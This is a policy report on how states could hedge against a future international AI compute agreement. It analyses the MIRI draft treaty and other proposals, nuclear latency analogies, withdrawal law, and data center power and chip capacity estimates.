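# Latent Capability Hedging Under an International AI Compute Agreement

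## What is latent capability hedging?

Latent capability hedging is the practice of complying with an agreement while deliberately keeping the means to do, fairly soon, something it forbids. The idea comes from nuclear policy, where analysts apply it to states that have no bomb but could build one quickly. It would matter in much the same way under a compute agreement, in which states limit how much computing power they may hold or use to train artificial intelligence. A state that joined such an agreement (a party) could stop every forbidden training run but keep its buildings, electricity supply, chips and engineers, which would give it a head start if it later changed its mind.

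### Why states could limit computing power

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs fit a very large body of text, images or other data. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, so developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

The Nvidia H100, the AI chip that analysts use as a common unit, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 percent of that. At this rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take a single H100 about 80 years, or a thousand of them a month. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s a month. Newer chips are faster, so fewer are needed, but a large run still takes thousands of specialized chips working together.

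The chips exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them close together in a data center with very fast links between the servers. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and its share of the servers, network and cooling roughly doubles that. A site with 100,000 H100s therefore needs about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Developers also need engineers to keep thousands of chips in sync and restart the job when some fail, and researchers to prepare the data and choose the settings the model's quality depends on.

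These needs make compute easier to limit than most ingredients of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that inspectors could verify a limit because AI chips are expensive and specialized, frontier work takes thousands of them, and their production depends on only a few suppliers. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow no more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, by the arithmetic above, would take five years to complete a run of that size.

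Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms, because these get more capability out of the same number of FLOP. Ideas are harder to count than chips, so they have to rely on such things as interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this restriction. Algorithmic research also matters for hedging. If it continues anywhere and its results spread, the chips that a state stores today could train a stronger model in five years than they could now, even if no one adds any chips.

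### Latent capability

*Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) recounts a February 2024 television interview in which Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, compared his country's nuclear program to the parts of a car. He said Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, but that each part served its own purpose. The comparison is a fair illustration of latent capability, which is the means to do a forbidden thing fairly soon, whether or not anyone intends to do it.

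In *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, Pilat describes a latent state as one that has many or all of the technologies, facilities, materials and skills needed for a nuclear weapon but has not built a working one. He traces latency to the dual-use nature of nuclear technology, which serves power stations as well as bombs. AI chips are even more plainly dual-use, since the same chip can answer customers' questions with an existing model in the morning and help train a new model in the afternoon.

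Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, defines latency as how quickly a state could develop a nuclear weapon from its current position if it chose to. He distinguishes this from self-sufficiency, which is how far a state could manage a long program without foreign help. Scholars had often confused the two. Stephen Meyer used ten indicators, including steel output and the supply of chemical engineers, and counted 34 states with a latent weapons capability in 1982. Richard Stoll's update put the number at 48 for 1992. (Only ten states have ever obtained nuclear weapons, according to Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*.) A later dataset rated Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test. Sagan argues that these scholars measured general industry and neglected fissile material, which every bomb requires.

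Ranking states on computer science graduates and power plants, without considering whether they can get chips, would repeat the mistake with AI. A better estimate starts from what a state still lacks. Sagan describes a 1977 study led by Albert Wohlstetter that did this for nuclear weapons. It estimated one year for nine states that already had access to fissile material, four years for fifteen that had a reactor but no separated material, and six years or more for everyone else. Sagan does not trust the numbers, which Wohlstetter's team derived from American experience, and he thinks any general measure of latency is likely to be a "chimera," because governments with the same technology differ in urgency, competence and unity. His objection is a good one and also applies to compute, but it counts against precise dates more than against the method, because a state that has chips but no electricity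 to run them must wait for the electricity, however well it is led.

### Hedging

Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) introduced nuclear hedging as a national strategy that lies between pursuing nuclear weapons and rolling back a weapons effort. Eisenstadt's *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy* (2023) defines hedging as pursuing, maintaining, or appearing to maintain a viable option to produce nuclear weapons with domestic means, or more briefly as latency plus intent.

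In 2011, Sagan defined a hedge as a deliberate government action that makes a future weapons program easier, a definition the article *Dynamic institutionalization* adopts. A state that only pretends to have an option is hedging under Eisenstadt's definition, but perhaps not under Sagan's. Sagan's definition also requires an act. If a building boom leaves a country with dozens of idle data centers on the day a compute agreement takes effect, its government has latent capability from that day. But it starts to hedge only when it does something to preserve the option, such as paying the owners to keep the power connected.

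Levite and Dalton estimate that a latent state is more than two years from a nuclear weapon and a hedging state more than six months. A "threshold" state, the most advanced kind of hedger, could build its first device within three to six months of deciding to. They say such a state has, besides hardware, an intention to reach the threshold, a program for getting there, a plan for turning the parts into weapons quickly, and some idea of how to use its position politically. An equally advanced AI hedge would include both the empty halls and a detailed schedule for filling them.

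The political scientist Vipin Narang sorts hedgers by their reasons for hedging. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022), a review of Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*, describes his scheme as a sequence of questions about whether the state faces an acute threat, whether a great power has formally promised to protect it, and whether its own politicians agree on wanting the bomb. Nobody has yet hedged against a compute agreement, so the AI counterparts below are hypothetical.

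- **Technical hedging** is the choice of a state without an acute threat. It develops relevant technology, and its position on weapons is "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never." A middle-sized country that funds chip design and large scientific computers, with no stated thought of leaving the agreement, would fit.
- **Insurance hedging** is the choice of a threatened state with a protector. Its position is "explicitly not now, but explicitly in the future if X happens," where X is usually the loss of protection. The AI counterpart is an ally of a leading AI power that relies on its partner's systems for defense, keeps powered buildings ready, and lets the partner know that it will train its own models if access ends.
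- **Hard hedging** is the choice of a threatened state that has no protector and no agreement at home. It is "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never." Here one might picture a government whose military wants to resume training and whose finance ministry does not, and which keeps its chips and its team together until one side wins.

The scheme is an awkward fit for the United States and China, the two most important parties. Each would see the other as the threat, and neither has a protector, so insurance hedging in Narang's strict sense is open mainly to their allies. By his logic the two would be hard hedgers, held back by domestic disagreement. If that disagreement ended, they might well "sprint," his word for open pursuit by a state too strong for others to stop. Shaw points out that Narang studied only states that had explored getting nuclear weapons, so his theory cannot explain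 why most states never did. The scheme can help classify AI hedgers, but it gives no estimate of how many parties would hedge.

### Breakout and breakout time

Breakout means leaving an agreement, or openly violating it, to build what it forbids. Breakout time is the time between deciding to break out and achieving the forbidden result. Warning time is what remains of that period once others have noticed.

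The endpoint used to measure breakout time is partly a convention. Eisenstadt explains that nuclear breakout time is traditionally measured to the point when a state has enough weapons-grade material for one device, although turning the material into a weapon takes longer. For compute, the endpoint could be when a training run passes the legal limit, when the model is finished, or when the state has put it to use, and these could be months apart. Two estimates of breakout time are comparable only if they use the same endpoint.

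Hedging can shorten both breakout time and warning time, as an invented example shows. Suppose a party has an empty hall with power and needs five months to install chips and three more to train a model. Its breakout time is eight months. If the other parties spot the chip deliveries after two months, they have six months of warning. If the chips had already been lawfully installed when the party decided to break out, its breakout time would be only three months, and there would be no new deliveries for the others to spot. They would have at most three months of warning, and less if they missed the start of training.

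Besides open breakout, Eisenstadt describes "sneak-out," which is production at a secret facility, and "creep-out," which is a slow build-up at declared ones. The AI version of sneak-out would be a hidden cluster of chips, and the AI version of creep-out would be a monitored data center that grows hall by hall, always with a commercial reason. He also extends "breakout" to cover ambiguous moves, such as taking highly enriched uranium to a site without inspectors, arguing that waiting for clear proof of bomb-making may leave no time to respond. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. Once others agree to treat an ambiguous act as breakout, a party can no longer carry it out as a lawful precaution, so a wide definition turns some hedgers into violators.

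### Hedge, violation or spare capacity

An engineer walking through a finished data center hall with a 100-megawatt power connection and no chips could not tell whether it was innocent spare capacity, a hedge, or cheating. It is spare capacity if a company built it for a customer who went elsewhere and is now looking for a new tenant. It is a hedge if the government pays the company to keep the hall empty and the connection live so that training can resume quickly if the agreement fails. It is cheating if the agreement requires parties to declare such halls and the government has hidden this one.

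The law determines whether a precaution is a hedge or a violation, and negotiators can change the law. If a new rule required states to declare empty data center halls, keeping one undeclared would go from a legal precaution to a breach. Where the law is silent, a state can go a long way. Wohlstetter's team, whom Sagan quotes, wrote of "nearing the bomb without breaking promises not to make it." Levite and Dalton observe that a threshold strategy assumes a state can reach the threshold without unequivocally crossing the legal bounds of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even if it strains the norms behind them.

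A hedge differs from spare capacity in its purpose, which is much harder to establish than the capacity itself. Specialists still disagree about Japan. Samuels and Schoff, in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, treat its plutonium program as part of a deliberate option, while *Dynamic institutionalization* attributes the program to domestic politics and the lack of a permanent solution for spent fuel. Some governments may have no settled purpose. Sagan takes up Itty Abraham's point that a government can be ambivalent, with leaders who are undecided or disagree about what a program is for. Similarly, an energy ministry, an army and a cloud company could all want the same empty data center hall for different reasons.

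The things a party might keep under a compute agreement fall into four families:

- **Power and buildings:** grid connections, generating plant and data center shells, which are finished or nearly finished data center buildings without AI chips.
- **Stored hardware:** chips, memory, networking equipment and spare parts that a state keeps in warehouses or in machines it has switched off.
- **People:** engineers and researchers who stay together, and in practice, so that they could run a large training job at short notice.
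- **Civilian programs:** permitted work, such as scientific computing or serving existing AI models to customers, that keeps the same machines and skills in use.

### The situation in December 2026

No cap on computing power is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the government statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when the two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI and Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved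 in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States does restrict AI chips unilaterally, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs among the strains on relations after the summit.

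## What would proposed compute agreements leave legal?

The most detailed draft of a compute agreement would put nearly all of its parties' AI chips under inspection, but it would set no limit on land, grid connections or data center shells. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published the draft in November 2025 as fifteen articles with commentary. They leave many details to unwritten annexes and call their numbers guesses, but the text is specific enough to compare with what a hedging party might want to keep.

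### The MIRI draft, article by article

Article IV of the MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, because dozens of models already exceed the main limit and the weights of many (the learned numbers that make up a model) are free to download. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to open its code and data to review, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in one to three weeks depending on how efficiently they run, a developer would need no permission. The technical body that administers the agreement could also authorize otherwise banned runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Hedgers would value that exception because a team training a very large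 driving model practices many of the skills needed for a forbidden run.

Article V covers any set of chips that exceeds the 16-H100 limit or has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on the chips. Parties would have 120 days to list these sets and bring them into declared sites that inspectors can visit. They would then update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The definition includes chips that are not running, such as a pallet of 17 H100s in a warehouse. Broken or surplus chips would also count until inspectors had certified their destruction. Smaller sets could stay outside the system if their owners did not link them together or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring.

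A party could therefore keep any number of idle chips if it declared them. The agreement could also force it to leave chips idle. Article VII calls for continuous checks on what declared chips are doing, and if the technical body could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the machines off, but not dismantle them, while inspectors verified that they stayed off. Strict enforcement could thus leave a party with whole halls of installed, connected and lawfully idle chips, which is a better starting point for breakout than most hedgers could arrange for themselves. However, inspectors would be present when the machines were switched back on.

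The technical body could also slow the links between chips, because training needs much faster links than inference (running a finished model). Parties would have to list the links attached to their declared chips, but no article requires them to list spare switches and cables in a warehouse. A party would need that equipment to turn an inference site back into a training site.

Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, starting with logic chips and their high-bandwidth memory. The article also contains the draft's only clause that limits hardware production expressly to prevent rapid breakout. The clause would allow, but not require, the Executive Council to cap annual chip production to prevent stockpiling. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could block a cap.

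Without a cap on computing power, lawful purchases alone could make breakout faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers, such as the one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, during which neither trains stronger models but both keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. If the country that is six months behind broke the agreement at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. If it did so two years later, it would need 5.74 months. These figures come from a hypothetical scenario, but the added computing power could speed up breakout even if neither country meant to hedge.

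Articles VIII and IX would require parties to forbid or closely supervise research on better general training methods, on training spread over many small sites, and on better AI chips, whatever the size of the experiment. Research for particular applications would remain unrestricted. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in selected organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. A government could lawfully employ these critical staff together on a permitted project.

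None of the draft's fifteen articles limits land, grid contracts or buildings without chips. The draft uses electricity only as evidence, when inspectors measure a declared site's consumption or intelligence agencies look for power lines to a hidden one. It would also give parties a legitimate reason to build, since moving scattered chips into inspected sites may require new data center space. Other proposals have the same omission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the controls in eight proposals into categories, none of which restricts empty buildings or unused power.

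There is a case for leaving these things legal. A hall without chips cannot train anything, and hospitals and factories also need grid connections. Scher and colleagues also deliberately accepted a shorter breakout time. They considered scrapping existing chips and the chip industry, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided that the benefits of running today's AI were worth the risk if monitoring worked. Their argument is stronger for chips than for empty halls, because inspectors would be monitoring the chips.

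### Two other designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023, written with Akash Wasil) also sets its main limit at 10^24 FLOP, but it bans possessing a system above that limit as well as training one. Read literally, it would outlaw keeping a copy of DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. This is stricter on old models than the MIRI draft, and probably unenforceable for models that anyone can download. Its hardware rules are much looser than the MIRI draft's. States would report their "large concentrations" of advanced chips, with no figure for what counts as large, and would negotiate about inspections later. The text defines "algorithmic improvement", but no article restricts research into it.

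A conditional treaty would allow much more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that national AI safety institutes set a training threshold. Developers could train above it as long as they passed audits of their models, security and management. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to pause that model's development. Cloud companies would report how much computing their customers use, and governments would monitor hardware sales, but the treaty would not cap any party's chips. Hedging would take almost no effort under such a treaty, because each party would already be running the largest training jobs it could afford and would still have all its staff and machines when a pause began.

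Limits on the speed of a computing site would constrain hedgers more. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the 2025 plan *A Narrow Path* combines a ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP with a ban on clusters faster than 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s. Even at its full theoretical speed, the fastest legal cluster would take about three years to perform 10^27 operations. A party that wanted to finish sooner would first have to build a faster cluster, which would itself break the agreement.

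The table compares the legal status of eight dormant assets under the three treaty designs.

| Dormant asset | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Grid contract | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Powered shell | Untouched until chips arrive | Untouched until chips arrive | Untouched, though states would look for data centers remotely |
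| Idle chips | Declared and monitored above 16 H100-equivalents | Declared in large concentrations | Sales and transfers monitored, no cap |
| Memory and networking stock | Memory monitored at the factory; spare networking equipment untouched | Probably untouched | Sales and transfers probably monitored |
| Trained staff | Possibly monitored, through interviews and job tracking | Untouched | Untouched |
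| Retained model weights | Untouched, but further training above 10^23 FLOP banned | Banned above 10^24 FLOP, regulated from 10^21 | Untouched apart from security audits of developers |
| Research below the training limit | Runs monitored from 10^22 FLOP; work on better general methods banned or monitored at any size | Regulated from 10^21 FLOP | Untouched |

The MIRI draft is lenient toward old weights and small sets of chips because of a judgment, made in August 2025, that running existing models could not bring superintelligence much closer. Stronger models have come out since. *The Closing Window* (2026) restates the MIRI regime and adds that if catastrophically dangerous systems existed, inspectors would also have to monitor inference, even on small clusters that could run them. Stored weights would then be one of the most worrying things a party could keep, because the party could use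 them without training anything.

### Where preparation becomes violation

A party with an empty powered hall breaks no article of the MIRI draft, so a case against it would have to draw on general treaty law. Much of that law is in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has never ratified but largely accepts as customary law. Article 26 obliges states to perform their treaties in good faith, but the International Court of Justice held in 1988, in a case between Nicaragua and Honduras, that good faith does not create an obligation where none would otherwise exist. It governs how a state carries out the duties it has. Splitting chips into lots of 16 to escape inspection would evade a duty under the MIRI draft, which expressly forbids it, but keeping an empty hall would not, even for a government that prepares to leave from the day it joins.

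Between signature and entry into force, Article 18 bars a signatory from defeating the treaty's "object and purpose." Suppose a government signs a compute agreement and spends the next six months buying chips. If it then declares them all, inspectors can do their work, and the other signatories probably have no complaint under Article 18. If it hides them, the system of declarations fails from the start, and the other signatories have a much stronger complaint.

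The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has had a similar problem since 1968. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but the treaty does not define manufacture. During the negotiations, the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal compared the way to a bomb to a ladder with many rungs, and asked at which rung it would be practical to stop a state. The legal scholar Daniel Joyner defends a narrow reading, in which a state manufactures a weapon only when it physically builds the device or its components. On a wider reading, research and purchasing also count if they serve a weapons program. The US State Department took the wider view in 2005, when it found Iran in violation of Article II although nobody had shown that Iran had built a weapon.

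William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Senate the best-known test for manufacture in July 1968. He did not think a complete definition was possible and proposed judging activities by their purpose. Facts indicating that an activity was meant to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would making components with no other use. Uranium enrichment and stocks of fissile material would be lawful if they belonged to a peaceful program under international safeguards.

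Foster's test would excuse most hedges against a compute agreement. Unlike a bomb, a training run needs very few components that have no other use, since chips, data halls, fast links and engineers all have ordinary customers. Evidence against a hedge would have to come from plans, such as a government's dated schedule for a 10^26 FLOP run or its orders to replace slow links on a set date. Foster also made inspection part of what keeps a stockpile lawful. Under the MIRI draft, declared chips would meet that condition, but an empty hall would not come under inspection. Another party could ask what the hall was for and expect an answer within five days, but a challenge inspection would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could refuse one on its own territory.

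Scher and colleagues also included a purpose test in their draft. Article I forbids a party to "seek to develop" superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Article II also presumes that anyone whose unauthorized AI development exceeds the limits has this aim, but that presumption helps only after someone has broken a limit. Before then, an accuser would have to show that a party with a data hall and a training schedule was seeking superintelligence, and the party could reply that it only wanted a slightly better model than its rival's. Extending Article I to cover preparations for any banned training run would close much of this gap, though the accuser would still need documents to prove what the party was preparing for.

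A legal hedge might still expose a state to attack. Article XII would permit sabotage or military force, as a last resort, on credible evidence that a state "imminently intends" to carry out forbidden development. A party that suddenly began moving chips into its empty data halls could be accused of such intent before it had trained anything.

### Leaving lawfully

A party that wants to resume training can also withdraw. Article X of the NPT lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and announced in January 2003 that it would be out the next day, on the grounds that only one day of the old notice was left. Many other parties still do not accept that it left legally.

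During the notice period, a departing party must still respect the agreement's limits but may do anything they don't cover. Under a compute agreement, it could spend those months connecting power, finishing data halls and recruiting staff. A longer notice period therefore gives a hedger more time to prepare as well as giving the other parties more time to respond.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how a state could leave a compute agreement. The paper surveys eight earlier treaties or treaty pairs and recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would work out when the limits could safely be relaxed. If the parties could not agree on the organization's conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could withdraw earlier on four months' notice. The paper's appendix gives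 the NPT's notice period as six months, but the treaty text says three.

The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading parties and starts building a site for them. The fastest frontier data center build so far took about four months, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale will take twelve. Finke reasons that members should be free to resume before the outsider can overtake them. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

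This reasoning protects the departing party better than those that stay. A party with nothing built could do little in four months, but if the agreement limited only training, one that already had powered shells could fill them with chips during the notice period and start a previously forbidden training run on the day it became legal. A fixed term has a similar weakness, as Finke acknowledges. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend its last months preparing, and the parties might have to extend the limits to cover those preparations.

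Drafters could also leave out the withdrawal clause, and Finke would do so if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. The Vienna Convention would then govern withdrawal. A party could leave with the consent of all the parties (Article 54). Otherwise it would have to show that the negotiators meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implied it (Article 56), or that circumstances had changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw (Article 62). Finke thinks an outsider overtaking the parties might meet the last test, although that danger is harder to call unforeseen if a drafter has written about it in advance.

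Miotti sets the notice period for withdrawal at six months. Scher and colleagues ask for twelve and add a much more demanding condition. Before leaving, a state would have to remove from its territory, or permanently disable, its equipment for making advanced chips and every set of chips above the 16-H100 limit. It would keep its power supply, data halls and staff, but would have trouble using them because the remaining parties would normally refuse to sell it new chips. If states obeyed this rule, the assets that the MIRI draft leaves untouched would be much less useful as a hedge.

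The difficulty is that a state leaving because it believes its supreme interests are at stake would have to help disarm itself. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a state that penalties failed to stop, and list stronger measures that their draft does not adopt. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, make chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their approval, or keep important sites in third countries that could seize them. These measures would not require the departing state's cooperation when it left, but each country would have to accept in advance that a rival or a foreign host could shut down machines its economy relied on.

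## Can power connections and empty data centers serve as reserve capacity?

Electricity and buildings are often the slowest parts of an AI data center to obtain, so a party that kept them ready could save years if it later broke out of the agreement. The draft agreements restrict neither, and counting chips would not reveal them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, partly because hidden data centers may be hard to find and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

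### From bare land to running chips

A developer first needs a site and permits. In the United States, the permits usually cover the building, its water use and the air pollution from its backup diesel generators, according to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large data centers through satellite images and public records. Local opposition can delay this step. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA), cites a count of 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, that stalled or failed in one quarter of 2025.

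The developer also asks for a grid connection. The grid operator studies whether its network can carry the extra load safely and what it would have to reinforce first. Developers who don't want to wait can generate power on site, usually with gas turbines. Spencer and Singh calculate that a 1-gigawatt data center would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines to be reliable enough, because turbines break down and need maintenance. It would also need batteries, because AI chips work in step, so their demand can jump faster than a turbine can respond. At one training site, demand rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second.

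Crews connect the site to the grid through a substation, where large transformers lower the voltage. Meanwhile, they construct the building, with chillers or cooling towers outside and, in newer designs, pipes that carry liquid to the machines. Finally, technicians bring in the racks (cabinets about the size of a refrigerator that hold the chips) and link them with network cables.

| Step | Recent estimate of the wait | Source |
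|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Varies with local rules and opposition | Epoch AI |
| Grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places | Spencer and Singh |
| Gas turbines, for on-site power | About 5 years for delivery | Spencer and Singh |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years on average | Spencer and Singh |
| Construction, from groundwork to 1 gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years | Epoch AI |
| Interior work, racks and network, once the roof is on | About 5 months | Epoch AI |

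Many of these waits overlap, because a developer can order transformers and put up walls while the grid operator finishes its study. The site can open only when the slowest item is done, which in much of the world is the grid connection.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) planned to take Colossus 2, its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt in 12 months. According to Epoch AI, the site's computing equipment alone could draw 946 megawatts by November 2026, which puts the whole site above 1 gigawatt. Developers can build this fast by not waiting for a grid connection. Spencer and Singh describe a Tennessee data center that started on more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines and scaled them down when a 150-megawatt grid connection arrived.

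In Santa Clara, California, new data centers have stood empty while waiting for full power. Digital Realty applied to build one there in 2019, and Fortune (2025) reported that it was still an empty shell. Stack Infrastructure's 48-megawatt project nearby was vacant for the same reason. The city's utility is spending $450 million on upgrades that it does not expect to finish until 2028, according to GovTech. There may be many more such buildings, since the IEA estimated in 2025 that grid constraints could delay about 20 percent of the data center capacity that companies plan to build worldwide by 2030.

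### How many chips would a 1-gigawatt shell hold?

Suppose a party has a finished building with power and cooling for 1 gigawatt in total. Cooling and electrical losses would use some of that power. Epoch AI estimates that total power is typically about 1.3 times the power of the computing equipment, so about 769 megawatts would be left for computing.

An H100 uses 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies this by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors and storage. Epoch AI's newer method adds 14 percent for other computing equipment on the site. For Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that Spencer and Singh describe as current, it is simplest to start with a whole rack, which holds 72 chips and draws about 130 kilowatts. A Blackwell chip in such a rack is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in the 8-bit arithmetic that most large training runs now use.

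| | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Total power of the site | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Left for computing equipment (divide by 1.3) | 769 MW | 769 MW |
| One chip with its share of the server or rack | 1.27 kW | 1.81 kW |
| With other computing equipment (multiply by 1.14) | 1.45 kW | 2.06 kW |
| Chips the site could run | 530,000 | 374,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 530,000 | 940,000 |

The Blackwell result agrees well with a real site. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts of computing equipment. At that ratio, the shell would hold about 950,000 H100-equivalents. The H100 result is more sensitive to the assumptions. It would rise to about 700,000 with the rounder figure of 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, which gave 140 megawatts for 100,000 chips.

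A shell filled with Blackwell chips running at 40 percent of peak speed would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 45 minutes and reach 10^26 FLOP in three days. In a breakout from such a site, getting and installing the chips would therefore take far longer than passing the limit.

A party that could get only Chinese chips would have a weaker reserve. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of computing equipment, whose Huawei Ascend chips provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a 1-gigawatt shell would hold about 370,000 H100-equivalents. China would need roughly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States for the same computing power, which makes spare grid capacity more valuable to it as a hedge.

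Most other states have too little electricity to hold a large reserve of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts would be about 25 percent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. Each of these countries could still support a few gigawatt-scale sites, and one site would be enough for the runs described above.

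### Powered shells

A powered shell is the most useful of these reserves and the most expensive to hold. In Epoch AI's cost model, the land, building, power and cooling cost $12 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, and the servers and network cost another $26 billion. For a site with 1 gigawatt of total power, this comes to about $9 billion for the powered shell and $20 billion for the servers and network. At a 7 percent annual cost of capital, the rate Spencer and Singh assume for on-site power plants, keeping the shell empty would cost about $650 million a year before maintenance.

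A bare building is much cheaper. Digital Realty typically spends 20 to 25 percent of the final construction cost on a shell before it prepares the inside for tenants, according to The Real Deal (2025). At that share, a shell for the 1-gigawatt example would cost around $2 billion, or $140 million a year. But its owner would still have to install the cooling and electrical equipment and, without a secured grid connection, could wait as long as the owners in Santa Clara.

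A shortage of powered shells can leave chips idle, as Microsoft found in late 2025. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" (TechRadar, *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*). He said he lacked "warm shells," his term for powered shells (Techzine, *Satya Nadella*). One more powered shell would have let a company in that position put chips to work within months.

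Chips have since become scarce too. Spencer and Singh report that high-bandwidth memory, which every advanced AI chip needs, began to limit AI server production in late 2025, and the shortage could last until at least late 2027. While it lasts, a party with an empty powered hall might have to wait for chips unless it had stored some.

A powered shell also becomes outdated, mainly because newer racks use far more electricity and give off more heat. Spencer and Singh put the power draw of a rack from Nvidia's 2020 generation at about 13 kilowatts, compared with 130 for Blackwell and 600 for Rubin, the generation after it. Racks of 1 megawatt are likely to follow. At 600 kilowatts each, about 1,100 racks would use all the power available for computing at a 1-gigawatt site. The densest racks need liquid cooling and may need different wiring, and both are expensive to change once a hall is finished.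 A hall designed for the racks of 2020 would have needed major work to take Blackwell racks five years later, and one designed for Blackwell could be outdated for the newest racks within two or three years.

This problem is less serious for a hedger than it looks. The hall could still run the chips it was designed for, or newer ones in less dense racks, and the grid connection would remain just as useful. The hedger could also leave the interior unfinished and choose the cooling when it was needed, though it would then take longer to start. If the MIRI draft's restrictions on chip research worked, racks would stop getting denser, and a hall built in 2026 might suit the best available chips for a decade.

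Without such limits, the shell would also fall behind other sites as they grew. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. With 769 megawatts for its machines, the example site would be the fourth largest that Epoch AI knows of today. If the record kept doubling at that rate, the site would have less than a fifth of the largest site's power 20 months from now.

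A data center hall can be empty for many legitimate reasons besides the lack of a tenant. The utility may be late in supplying power, or the owner may stop construction partway, as Microsoft did on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, also did not want to buy too many chips of one generation, according to Wccftech. A company with this preference will sometimes have finished space that stays empty until the next generation arrives.

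Working data centers have spare power too. Spencer and Singh cite a study by the Electric Power Research Institute in which very large facilities used 75 percent of their grid capacity on average over a year, and smaller shared ones used 57 percent. At 75 percent, a 1-gigawatt site would leave 250 megawatts unused on average. Operators need much of this margin for peaks and future growth, so a party could not use all of it for more chips, but it could probably use some without asking for a new connection.

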